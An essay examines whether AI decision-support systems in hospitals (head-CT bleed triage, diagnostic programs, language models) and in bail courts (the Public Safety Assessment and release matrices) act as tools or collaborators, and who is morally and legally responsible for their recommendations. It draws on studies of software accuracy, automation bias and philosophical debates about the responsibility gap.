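# Tool or Collaborator? AI Decision Support in Healthcare and Criminal Justice, and Who Answers for Its Recommendations

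## What decision-support systems do in clinics and courts

Decision support is software that gives a professional an alert, a score, a recommendation or an argument but leaves the formal decision to them. Hospitals use it to flag scans, warn of infections and draft notes. Courts, mostly in the United States, use it to estimate whether an arrested person will return for trial. Some of this software does arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper, while other systems use neural networks trained on hundreds of thousands of images, or large language models, which are trained on text and can produce answers and arguments in ordinary language.

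Writers disagree about whether these systems are tools or collaborators. A tool serves an end set by its user, who judges its output and answers for it. A collaborator helps form the judgment itself. The word "collaborator" describes a function, so a system could be one without being a moral agent, the kind of being that can deserve blame. Medical researchers already speak of collaboration. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and applied the term to any arrangement in which people and AI systems jointly contribute to a healthcare task. Regulators' documents tend to describe the systems as tools.

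### A possible bleed on a head CT

Suppose a man of seventy falls at home, hits his head and arrives at the emergency department confused. A CT scanner takes X-ray slices through his skull so that doctors can check for bleeding inside it. The hospital's imaging system sends the slices to a neural network, which classifies them as showing bleeding or not. If it detects bleeding, the software notifies the radiologist and moves the scan up the worklist. Some products also highlight the suspicious region in colour. The radiologist sees a thin bright line along the falx (the fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain) and has to decide whether it is blood.

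The software also has trouble with that line. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran a commercial program on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva without showing anyone its output. It raised 101 false flags, 35 of them for thickened membrane along the falx or the similar fold above the cerebellum. It also missed 53 bleeds, including 19 fresh ones only 2 to 5 millimetres thick, mostly along those folds.

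Some products' flags deserve more weight than others. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems on 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. The systems' flags were right 51, 54 and 80 per cent of the time. The best system, made by Aidoc, found 159 of the 176 bleeds and wrongly flagged only 39 of the 3,726 scans without a bleed, about one in a hundred. But because scans without a bleed outnumbered those with one by 21 to 1, those 39 mistakes made up a fifth of all its flags.

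The flags could still have helped. The first radiologist to read each scan, usually a trainee, missed 24 bleeds, and the Aidoc system flagged 17 of them. At least one of the three systems flagged each of the eight bleeds that both the first reader and the specialist who later checked the scan had missed. Nobody re-examined the scans that both radiologists and all three systems had called clean, so any bleeds they all missed are not counted. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that a first reader working with the Aidoc system would find 96 per cent of bleeds, up from 86, if the reader accepted every correct flag and dismissed every false one. No radiologist in the study saw the flags, and in practice radiologists may dismiss some correct flags and accept some false ones.

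The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software. Its *Product Classification* defines the category as software that provides no information from the image beyond triage and notification. In March 2026 the agency cleared Annalise Enterprise, which flags suspected stroke damage on the same type of scan. The clearance documents (FDA, 2026) warn that a missing notification does not rule out the condition, and that the product can move a scan up the worklist but never down. They also quote the terms of an older bleed-flagging product, under which notified clinicians are "ultimately responsible for reviewing full images per the standard of care". Courts judge negligence against the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional would have done.

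On paper, then, the flag is a modest tool, but its timing complicates this. In an AI-first workflow, the radiologist sees the system's answer before forming a view, and in an AI-second workflow only afterwards. A triage flag is AI-first by design, so the radiologist opens the scan already looking for bleeding.

### Nine recorded facts and a bail decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk assessment instrument, a formula or model that scores a defendant's chance of missing court or being rearrested. Researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions and checked it on another 500,000, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). It is AI only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026) reports that its weights appear to come from logistic regression, a long-established method for estimating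 the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and were then rounded to whole numbers. They could identify only one machine-learning system in actual use for risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Court staff look up the nine factors in official records. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) forbids them from using anything the defendant says in an interview. Staff still use some judgment. When another state's records don't make clear whether a conviction was a felony, they normally count it as a misdemeanour. Software then adds up the points.

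Consider an invented defendant, aged 22, whom the police have arrested for a theft serious enough for detention to be legally possible. He has one charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing last year. The tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these points (a dash means that the factor does not count towards that outcome):

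| Factor | His record | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearings, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
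| Missed hearings, older | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No violence flag** |

Each jurisdiction turns the scores into a recommendation with its own matrix, a grid that matches pairs of scores to conditions of release. Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) assigns a defendant with scores of 4 and 5 to Release Level 2, which means court reminders and a check-in at least once a month. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) gives the same defendant a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week.

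Suppose his old conviction had brought a sentence of incarceration. That adds two points and raises his new-arrest score to 6. Montana moves him to Release Level 3, with two check-ins a month and money bail if the judge orders it. New Jersey's framework yields "No Release Recommended". Yet Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* states that a no-release recommendation "has no place" in a matrix. The formula produced the same numbers in both states, and the advice to keep the man in jail came from a policy that New Jersey's courts wrote. Determining who answers for that advice requires looking at the policy as well as the formula and the judge.

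The score is a weak predictor of what any one person will do. In Montana, 46 per cent of people with the top new-arrest score were not rearrested in cases that closed between 2023 and 2025. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of how well six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, separate people who go on to fail from those who do not. The results ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

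Mapping Pretrial Risk explains that in New Jersey the prosecution and the defence can both argue at the hearing that the result misrepresents the defendant. The judge may follow the recommendation or depart from it, and also has information that the formula lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples, but add that fatigue or a defendant's demeanour can sway a judge while predicting little. Their review finds that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

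### From an alert to an action

Decision-support systems differ in how far their output enters the professional's reasoning. The scale below runs from least to most.

| What the system supplies | In the clinic | In court |
|---|---|---|
| An alert | A flag on a head CT; a sepsis warning | The PSA's violence flag |
| A score | A probability of weak heart function, from an ECG | The PSA's scores from 1 to 6 |
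| A proposed diagnosis or outcome | A hip fracture marked on an X-ray for the doctor to confirm | "No Release Recommended" |
| A ranking of options | Candidate diagnoses in order of likelihood | Precedents in order of relevance |
| A conversation | A doctor talks a case through with a language model | A judge tries out a line of reasoning on a language model |
| An action without prior sign-off | An insulin pump that adjusts the dose | Automatic hearing reminders; no example for the bail decision itself |

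A system's place on the scale has little to do with its technical sophistication. The head-CT network is far more complex than the PSA, yet its output is a yes or a no. Many systems also occupy several places on the scale at once. New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *CJA RA Bench Card* (2026) prints a score from 0 to 25, the share of similar defendants who came back to court (from 30 to 96 in 100) and a recommendation together. In New Orleans, the violence flag serves as a warning and, under City of New Orleans' *PSA DMF*, also raises the defendant's risk level by one. Even CT triage takes a small action without sign-off when it reorders the worklist.

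A system that proposes a diagnosis is harder to describe as a tool. A professional who receives an alert or a score still has to form a judgment, but one who receives a proposed diagnosis starts from an answer and checks it. Strong and colleagues call this propose-and-verify, and they describe hospital coding specialists who treat the software's output as a "rough draft" to correct. A language model used in conversation (a conversational model) can also give reasons and reply to objections, which is much of what a colleague does. Some designs go further and let the software settle routine cases, passing only selected ones to a human expert.

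### Relying on a system and departing from it

Automation bias means following automated advice when other available information shows it to be wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might report a calcified artery as a bleed because the software marked it, or skim an unflagged scan and overlook a thin bleed. Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means giving sound advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. False alarms encourage under-reliance and slow down reading. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study in which a false flag added over a minute to the median reading time.

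An override occurs when a professional departs from the system's recommendation. A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment. An ideal radiologist would reject about half the flags from the weakest of the three Stockholm systems and a fifth of those from the Aidoc system. To tell good judgment from stubbornness, a researcher needs to know which recommendations were right. That is much harder to find out for bail decisions, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if free.

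Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain the basis for an output in terms that its user, or the person it affects, can assess. The PSA does well by this standard because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print all nine answers and all three scores in each report, so a defence lawyer can find a wrong entry and have it corrected. By contrast, a coloured patch on a CT scan shows where the network found something but not why it counts as blood. Even with the PSA, anyone can check the sum without learning why a pending charge adds three points. Communications of the ACM's *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* argues that the public might demand that explanation too, and that judges should get probabilities instead of labels such as "high risk", which lead people to overestimate the danger.

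Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, override or stop a system. Requiring a person's signature does not provide oversight if that person lacks the time, information or authority to disagree.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the radiologist decides the bright line is only membrane, the man goes home, and he dies of the bleed the software had flagged. The question "Who is responsible?" could then mean several things.

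Asking who is responsible for a death may mean asking what caused it. The radiologist's report contributed, and perhaps so did the hospital that left one trainee to cover the night, or a vendor whose software's earlier false alarms had led staff to ignore real ones. Software can cause harm in this sense, as a faulty brake can.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and it usually requires control over what happened and knowledge of what was at stake. When a harm occurs and nobody meets those conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

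Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. A radiologist who makes a mistake owes the patient's family and the hospital an account of it, even if any competent colleague might have made the same mistake.

Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm. According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a radiologist's liability requires harm, a causal link and fault, whereas defects in medical equipment can bring liability without fault. A manufacturer can therefore owe compensation without being to blame. American judges, by contrast, are accountable through written reasons and appeals but immune from damages suits over judicial acts. The software can also shift liability between people. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli,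 Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. Critics use the term "liability sink" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

### Whose autonomy

Debates about AI and autonomy often confuse the autonomy of professionals with that of patients and defendants. Professional autonomy is the freedom of a doctor or judge to decide based on their own reading of the case. A patient's autonomy is a say over what happens to his own body, which the law protects mainly through informed consent. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* contends that medical AI has weakened the physician's role in disclosure and left the right to informed consent "somewhat hollow". A defendant is not asked for consent, and his autonomy lies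 in his liberty and in his chance to see and contest the material the court uses against him.

These interests can conflict. A judge may use professional autonomy to override a matrix's recommendation of release and jail the defendant. Likewise, a doctor's freedom to ignore a flag does not help a patient who never learns about it.

Hospitals have long had human collaborators whose work someone else signs. In Geneva, a trainee writes the preliminary report on a head CT, and a senior radiologist approves the final version. The trainee is a collaborator, but the senior radiologist answers for the final report. The trainee can also answer for part of it by explaining the reading and facing the consequences of a bad one, neither of which decision-support software can do. This raises the question of whether calling the software a tool or a collaborator changes who must answer for the decision.

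## Arguments over whether the system is a tool or a collaborator

A decision-support system can change what a professional concludes even if it has no purposes of its own and cannot be held accountable for anything. The labels "tool" and "collaborator" are therefore of little use until it is clear how the system's output influences the professional's judgment.

### How advice enters a judgment

Advice that arrives first pulls later estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) name it one of the two most common causes of faulty diagnostic reasoning. The other is premature closure, settling on an answer before considering all the evidence. Both seem to be more common among experts.

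In principle the order of the evidence should make no difference. Each piece multiplies the odds of a bleed, and multiplication gives the same result either way round. In the Stockholm comparison of head-CT software, the best system's flags were right about four times for every time they were wrong, so a flag on its own puts the odds at 4 to 1. Suppose the radiologist, who hasn't seen the flag, judges that a line of this kind is three times as common with thickened membrane as with blood. That cuts the odds to 4 to 3, or 57 per cent. Now suppose she has seen the flag, and because of it the same line strikes her as three times as common with blood. The odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. She has counted the flag twice, once as a flag and once as her own observation. (The sum also assumes that her mistakes and the software's are unrelated, which is doubtful along the falx, a weak spot for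 this kind of software.)

*Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) raises the concern that physicians may also deliberately look at the machine's diagnosis first and then work backwards to one of their own that fits.

Advice also narrows the options people consider. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, build their argument on an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding comes in short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The doctor could prescribe a full dose of blood thinners, a short course, a clot-dissolving drug, or no drug and close monitoring. She is leaning towards monitoring when a program recommends the full dose. Now she has a proposal to accept or reject, and she may never think of the short course. Beger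 (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, calls this kind of influence "soft delegation", in which the system steers the doctor's attention and leaves her fewer options, even though nobody has handed the decision over.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, compare a doctor who rejects a colleague's second opinion with one who rejects a program's. The colleagues can trade reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to order more tests. The doctor who disagrees with a program can't change its output by giving reasons. She can't ignore the output, because a second opinion is meant to check her, and she can't refute it either, so the burden of proof falls on her. Something similar can happen in court. A judge who releases a man against "No Release Recommended" may have to justify that decision if the police arrest him again, whereas a judge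 who jails him can cite the recommendation.

Unlike a score or a coloured patch on a scan, a language model can give reasons, in sentences a doctor could paste into the notes and later remember as her own thinking. *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) collects rival views on the use of these models in research. In one contribution, Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West point out that people can't help making sense of fluent text, because they process language by reflex. That is a reason to expect doctors to mistake a model's reasoning for their own, though only trials that vary whether doctors see the model's answer before or after forming their own can measure the size of the effect.

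A stethoscope carries a sound, and the doctor has to decide what the sound means. A laboratory test is a harder case, because a raised troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) can fix a doctor's mind on a heart attack. But the laboratory reports a quantity and leaves the diagnosis to her. A troponin level can count against her diagnosis, but it doesn't supply another one. Sokol and colleagues add that doctors can safely use laboratory tests and MRI scanners without understanding their inner workings, because manufacturers, certifying bodies and calibration staff have taken responsibility for keeping them reliable. The doctor still draws the conclusion from the measurement. Much diagnostic software delivers the conclusion itself, which is why Sokol and colleagues think "decision support" is the wrong name for it.

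### From the Greek Oracle to a reference work

Medicine had a version of this argument long before language models. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall that the early 1970s brought both a call for computers to augment doctors' reasoning and the first "expert systems", programs that matched human experts on narrow but difficult tasks. MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe's program for infectious disease, applied hand-written rules. INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh project that began in 1971, aimed to cover all of internal medicine. Its builders, Miller, Pople and Myers, later presented it as something like a colleague, using the word "consultant" in the title of their paper, *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*.

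*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* (Miller, 2010) describes how Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, built INTERNIST-1. Myers thought aloud over hard cases while Pople analysed his logic. Their first version searched chains of cause and effect in the body, but they abandoned it after a year because running times grew exponentially with the number of findings. The next version relied on disease profiles drawn from the medical literature. A finding entered a profile only if two separate groups had reported it, and each profile typically took two to four weeks of full-time reading.

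In 1982 the team tested the program on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The results were impressive, but the program could not represent how an illness develops over time. Users might enter the same list of findings for appendicitis, which develops within hours, and Crohn's disease, which can persist for years, with only the word "acute" or "chronic" to tell them apart.

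Eight years later, Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, rejected the role that they and other developers had given such programs. In the oracle model, the physician supplies the facts of the case and waits for an answer. They thought this ambition had helped to keep diagnostic programs out of general use. Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference, took what *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* calls a "much more interactive and user-controlled approach". It kept INTERNIST-1's knowledge base in its existing form, but doctors now used it as a reference work rather than an oracle.

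In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller (1994) reported that no single diagnostic program was widely used, but that diagnostic systems, many of them simple, were by then everywhere.

### Instrument, collaborator or workflow

On the instrument view, something without goals or a conscience can only be used as a tool. Beger defends a version of this view, arguing that an AI system cannot recognise that a patient is frightened, so people who rely on one are betting on its design and testing and have no relationship with it. Kempt and Nagel argue more strictly that cooperation needs a common purpose, such as the recovery that a surgeon and an anaesthetist both want for their patient. Drivers in traffic only coordinate, since each adjusts to the others while pursuing a separate goal. If a program has no goals, then a doctor and a program don't cooperate, however good its output.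 Miller, who spent decades building such systems, similarly argues that a program should only assist the clinician, because diagnosis means drawing out part of a patient's life story, often over a long time.

This argument shows only that the word "cooperation", on one definition, doesn't fit, which Kempt and Nagel themselves call a merely conceptual concern. The program may still have a considerable effect on the doctor. Beger, for example, insists that AI is "something" and not "someone", but also warns of soft delegation.

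Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How generative AI reconfigure clinician–AI and clinician–patient relationships*, take the functional collaborator view. They describe clinical reasoning as a chain that runs from framing the problem, through weighing the evidence, to deciding on diagnosis and treatment. Earlier software entered the chain only where the clinician chose, and the clinician had to interpret its signals. A language model can produce something like the whole chain in prose, which doctors use to reason with each other. Shen and colleagues therefore call it a "cognitive collaborator". They also foresee arrangements in which patients question the model directly, including one where the doctor steps in only in particular situations.

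The paper is a short letter without data, and it oversimplifies the history. INTERNIST-1 was meant to help with a patient's workup and to reach multiple diagnoses, which is most of the diagnostic chain. Language models have reduced the effort involved. INTERNIST-1's users had to express a case in a fixed vocabulary that eventually grew to about 5,000 findings, while a doctor can now describe a patient in her own words and argue with the reply. That makes software far more likely to take part in the reasoning, but it doesn't show how often it does.

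In the debate about science, Eric Schulz and five colleagues also argue that a language model is more like a human collaborator than a software tool. They compare it to a knowledgeable research assistant who does excellent work but sometimes gets things wrong, and they had GPT-4 write the first draft of their contribution from meeting notes. But they hold the human authors entirely responsible for the finished work. Bender, Bergstrom and West reply that these models capture the distribution of words, not the information that readers get from them, and recommend small specialised tools. Some of their doubts about performance no longer hold for later models. Their objection that nobody intended the generated sentences is harder to dismiss, because readers have nobody to ask what a sentence meant.

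In the workflow view, a system's role depends on whose answer comes first and who may depart from it. Sokol and colleagues come close to this view when they distinguish three levels of integration. Software can complete a task by itself, produce a recommendation for a person to accept or reject, or help a person think, for instance by listing several choices and their likely consequences. They want designers to choose the level separately for each activity, so a hospital might automate data collection and leave the diagnosis to a doctor with some help from software. The same head-CT network can direct a radiologist's attention if it runs before she looks at the scan, or check her work if it runs after she has written her report.

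I find no better explanation than this for the history of INTERNIST-1, but the workflow view has its own weak spots.

A hospital can tell doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the system's output, but a busy doctor may type in a placeholder and wait for it. A triage flag has to come before the doctor's judgment because it helps set the order in which cases are reviewed. Doctors may also have a right to disagree in theory but not in practice, and Beger asks whether time pressure will make deferring to the system the easiest option. The form of the output matters too, whenever it arrives. A yes or no after the doctor's diagnosis gives her a reason to look again, but she may abandon a correct diagnosis after reading a page of fluent argument.

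### When the output and the doctor disagree

Philosophers have mostly approached the problem through the epistemology of disagreement, which asks how far people should change their minds when they learn that someone else disagrees. On the equal-weight view, two people with similar competence and the same evidence should each give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, so each should become less confident.

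*On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) considers what a clinician should do when an algorithm disagrees with them. In the paper's example, as Pozzi and colleagues recount it, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with about equal confidence. Without knowing how the algorithm reached its result, the dermatologist can't tell how much weight to give it. Deferring looks reasonable, since the developers probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. Grote and Berens's larger claim, however, is that these systems bring trade-offs, both in what clinicians can know and in what they ought to do, and do not straightforwardly improve decisions.

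Kempt and Nagel deny that the algorithm is a peer. A medical expert backs a diagnosis with reasons that a colleague can challenge, whereas the systems they discuss pick up correlations in their training data. Explanation software can list the features that most influenced an output, but the doctor has to interpret the list, and her own assumptions affect how she does so. A good track record supports trusting the system in general, but it doesn't show whether the doctor or the system is right about a particular patient.

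They consider the reply that any second opinion, human or automated, is just more evidence for the doctor to weigh, so nobody needs a theory of peers. They reject it because doctors in practice treat a colleague's second opinion as an assessment equal to their own. The reply seems stronger than they allow for software, since evidence doesn't need to come from a peer to be worth weighing.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The physician makes a diagnosis, and the system then produces one. If the two match, the physician doesn't need to do anything more. If they conflict, the physician must consult another physician. To explain why, Kempt and Nagel imagine a doctor who asks a highly reliable colleague for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel argue that the doctor shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's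 diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

In the Stockholm scans, the best system flagged 17 bleeds that the first reader had missed, failed to flag 10 that the reader had found, and raised 39 false flags. If the first readers raised no false alarms of their own, the rule would have sent those 66 scans out of 3,902 to another physician, which is a light load. But the reader and the system both missed seven more bleeds, and because they agreed, the rule would not have sent those scans to another physician.

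Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, objected to this imbalance and argued that the burden of proof should be symmetrical. Pozzi and colleagues develop the objection, noting that a doctor and a system can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. The agreement may then strengthen the doctor's confidence in the mistake, a problem known as false confirmation. Following the rule also takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lung may not have, and the second physician may propose yet another treatment.

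Their alternative is to ask where the disagreement comes from. In the invented case, the program has the scan and perhaps the patient's record, while the doctor has also seen that the patient is stable and heard that he fears blood thinners after a bad experience. Or they may have the same facts and weigh them differently. The full dose guards against another clot and monitoring guards against a bleed, so both choices are cautious, and the doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can cover every kind of disagreement. That is probably right about treatment, where values matter as much as facts, but it gives a tired doctor on a night shift little guidance. A compromise also isn't necessarily correct, because if the doctor and the program disagree about whether a scan shows blood, one of them is wrong.

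Bail hearings already have some of what Kempt and Nagel want to add, because the lawyers on both sides can contest the score and give their reasons before the judge decides. However, the judge has no second judge to consult on the spot.

### Is the software part of the doctor's mind?

Another line of thought removes the second party by treating the tool as part of the user's own thinking. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some thinking takes place partly outside the head. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. They claimed that when he looks up a museum's address, his notebook plays the role that memory plays for other people. The notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and endorsed its contents when he wrote them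 down.

A conversational model that stays open on a doctor's desk all day might meet the conditions about access, but it fails the last condition because the doctor never endorsed what the model produces. The condition of automatic trust is troublesome because a doctor who meets it has stopped checking the output, which is how automation bias takes hold. A system therefore becomes less useful as a check on the doctor as it comes closer to being part of her mind. The argument also does not help those who want to call the system a collaborator. If its output counts as the doctor's own thought, she must answer for all of it, with no colleague to share the responsibility.

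Sokol and colleagues favour a looser idea, distributed cognition, in which thinking is work that a group divides among specialised people and machines. A hospital already divides a diagnosis this way among its wards, laboratories and scanners. The idea describes hospitals well, but it leaves open who is responsible for the result. For laboratories, that question was settled by people taking on specific duties.

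### Two inferences that fail

A system can shape a judgment without sharing responsibility for it, although some people argue otherwise. A misprinted dose in a reference book can shape a prescription, yet nobody holds the book responsible, though they may well blame the publisher. Kempt and Nagel write that everyone in an operating theatre shares responsibility because each person's correct contribution is necessary for success. By that test alone, the ventilator would share responsibility too. The anaesthetist differs from the ventilator because she can answer for her part, as can the trainee radiologist in Geneva.

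Giving software a share of the responsibility would also create a responsibility gap. If a program bore a third of the responsibility for a missed bleed, the family would be owed part of an explanation by something that cannot give one. The program's influence may still change what people owe. Kempt and Nagel discuss the argument that a doctor who follows a highly accurate system is somewhat less to blame when it is wrong. They answer that accuracy doesn't excuse her from making a diagnosis herself. Either way, the argument concerns her share of the responsibility and perhaps that of the people who built, certified or bought the system.

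The opposite inference, that a system which cannot be blamed influences a decision no more than an instrument does, is also mistaken. Blame depends on capacities such as understanding and control, while influence depends on when the output arrives, what form it takes and the burden of departing from it. New Jersey's release matrix is a printed grid with no capacities, yet it can turn a score into a recommendation of jail. The dead colleague's diagnosis would influence any conscientious doctor, although the colleague can no longer answer for it. When courts say that AI has no judgment, they are describing its capacities, and they could be entirely right even if judges and doctors rely on it heavily.

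Nobody tests how persuasive a stethoscope is, and a hospital that mistakenly puts a language model in the same category may see no reason to test that either. It may measure how often the model is right but not how often its doctors abandon a correct diagnosis after reading the model's answer. Someone at the hospital also decides whether doctors see that answer before or after they record their own. That person controls a good part of the model's influence and, unlike the model, can explain the decision.

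## Arguments over who is responsible for a recommendation

When a radiologist using AI software misses a bleed on a head CT, the radiologist, the developer and the manager who set up the software all influenced the report, and each can point to something only the others controlled. The radiologist looked at the scan but didn't build the software. The developer has never heard of the patient, and the manager, who decided when the software's flag would appear, may never have read a head CT.

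### Control and knowledge

The two classical conditions of moral responsibility are control and knowledge. A person has control if she acts freely and could have acted differently. Writers disagree about how much she must know. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, requires her to know the particular facts surrounding her action. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, require only that she could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

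A clinician with decision support formally keeps full control, but Smith and colleagues describe the pressure she may face to use it. A national body may endorse the system, the hospital may buy it, her insurer may expect her to use it, and the patient may ask for it. She can refuse only by resisting all of them. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys a system with a better record than its doctors and reduces the doctors to "controllers" of its output. Because checking takes less time than diagnosing, the clinic also gives them more patients. Most of the doctors would probably come to accept whatever the system proposed.

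Her knowledge is also limited if she can't see how the system reached its answer. The developer warns her to double-check the output but also tells her the system can find things she can't. Smith and colleagues call this a no-win dilemma. She is at fault if she follows a wrong output or rejects a right one, and she has no way to tell which outputs are right.

The developer also has less control over a neural network than over a conventional program, where someone can find the faulty line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its developer has to test it to find out what it does. If the machine goes on learning after the sale, its behaviour also depends on where the buyer uses it. Matthias describes the programmer's role as changing from coder to "creator of software organisms".

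A judge with a PSA report has more knowledge and control, because the formula is open and fixed and she may depart from the recommendation. She doesn't know what the defendant will do if she releases him, but she couldn't learn that from any explanation of the formula. The researchers who built the formula can predict the score for any set of answers, but they don't control how a court uses the score.

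### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies in a manual what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, unless the machine departs from its specification, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This division fails for a machine that learns in use, because no manual can specify what it will do and because it learns partly by making errors. Neither the operator nor the maker could have predicted a particular error, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either. Society must then give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

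One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its builders made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse, so some healthy patients will receive a frightening diagnosis. In a footnote, Matthias argues against having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available.

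Decision support is exactly the case the footnote excludes. Hospitals with a radiologist on duty still buy the software because it tends to miss different things and can catch what she overlooks. A person who might have caught the error was therefore present, and the gap opens only to the extent that she had no real chance to check. Matthias does say that supervision fails when a machine has an informational advantage over its operator, but his argument about machines that learn in use does not apply to a network whose weights the manufacturer fixed before sale.

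The arguments also differ over what the maker had to foresee. Matthias focuses on the particular error, and he doesn't accept statistics about how often a machine goes wrong as a way to settle responsibility. For Smith and colleagues, it is enough to foresee the kind of error. They describe the outputs of an opaque system as "foreseeably unforeseeable", which makes the risk of harm itself foreseeable. Their standard seems better for medicine, where nobody excuses a drug company because it couldn't predict which patient would react badly. A maker of head-CT software could likewise plan for mistakes along the falx, like those in the Geneva test, as a kind of error.

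Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology has opened a responsibility gap. He opposes both the pessimists, who want to scale back or halt AI, and the optimists, who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that it exists. An obvious objection is that although people can always find somebody to hold responsible, Matthias worried about whether doing so would be just.

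Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, responds to the objection by separating blame from answerability, the duty to give one's reasons to those one has harmed. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over and kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed.

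Many philosophers reject this. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident reflects nothing about the driver's. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument and claims only to give the best explanation of what the driver ought to do next. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, observe that disputes about the gap map onto much older debates in the theory of responsibility, as this one does. A harm can leave a gap if responsibility means blame, but Kiener finds an abundance of responsible people if it means answerability. Even a reader who agrees with Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some gaps are welcome could accept a duty to explain, since people often have to explain things nobody blames them for.

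### Many hands and one signature

Engineers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers and the user may all have contributed to a harm, and an outsider can't easily tell who should answer for which part. This is known as the problem of many hands. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, find it throughout medical AI, where the people who collect the data, build the model and treat the patient report to separate authorities. No authority oversees the whole process, and information is lost between stages.

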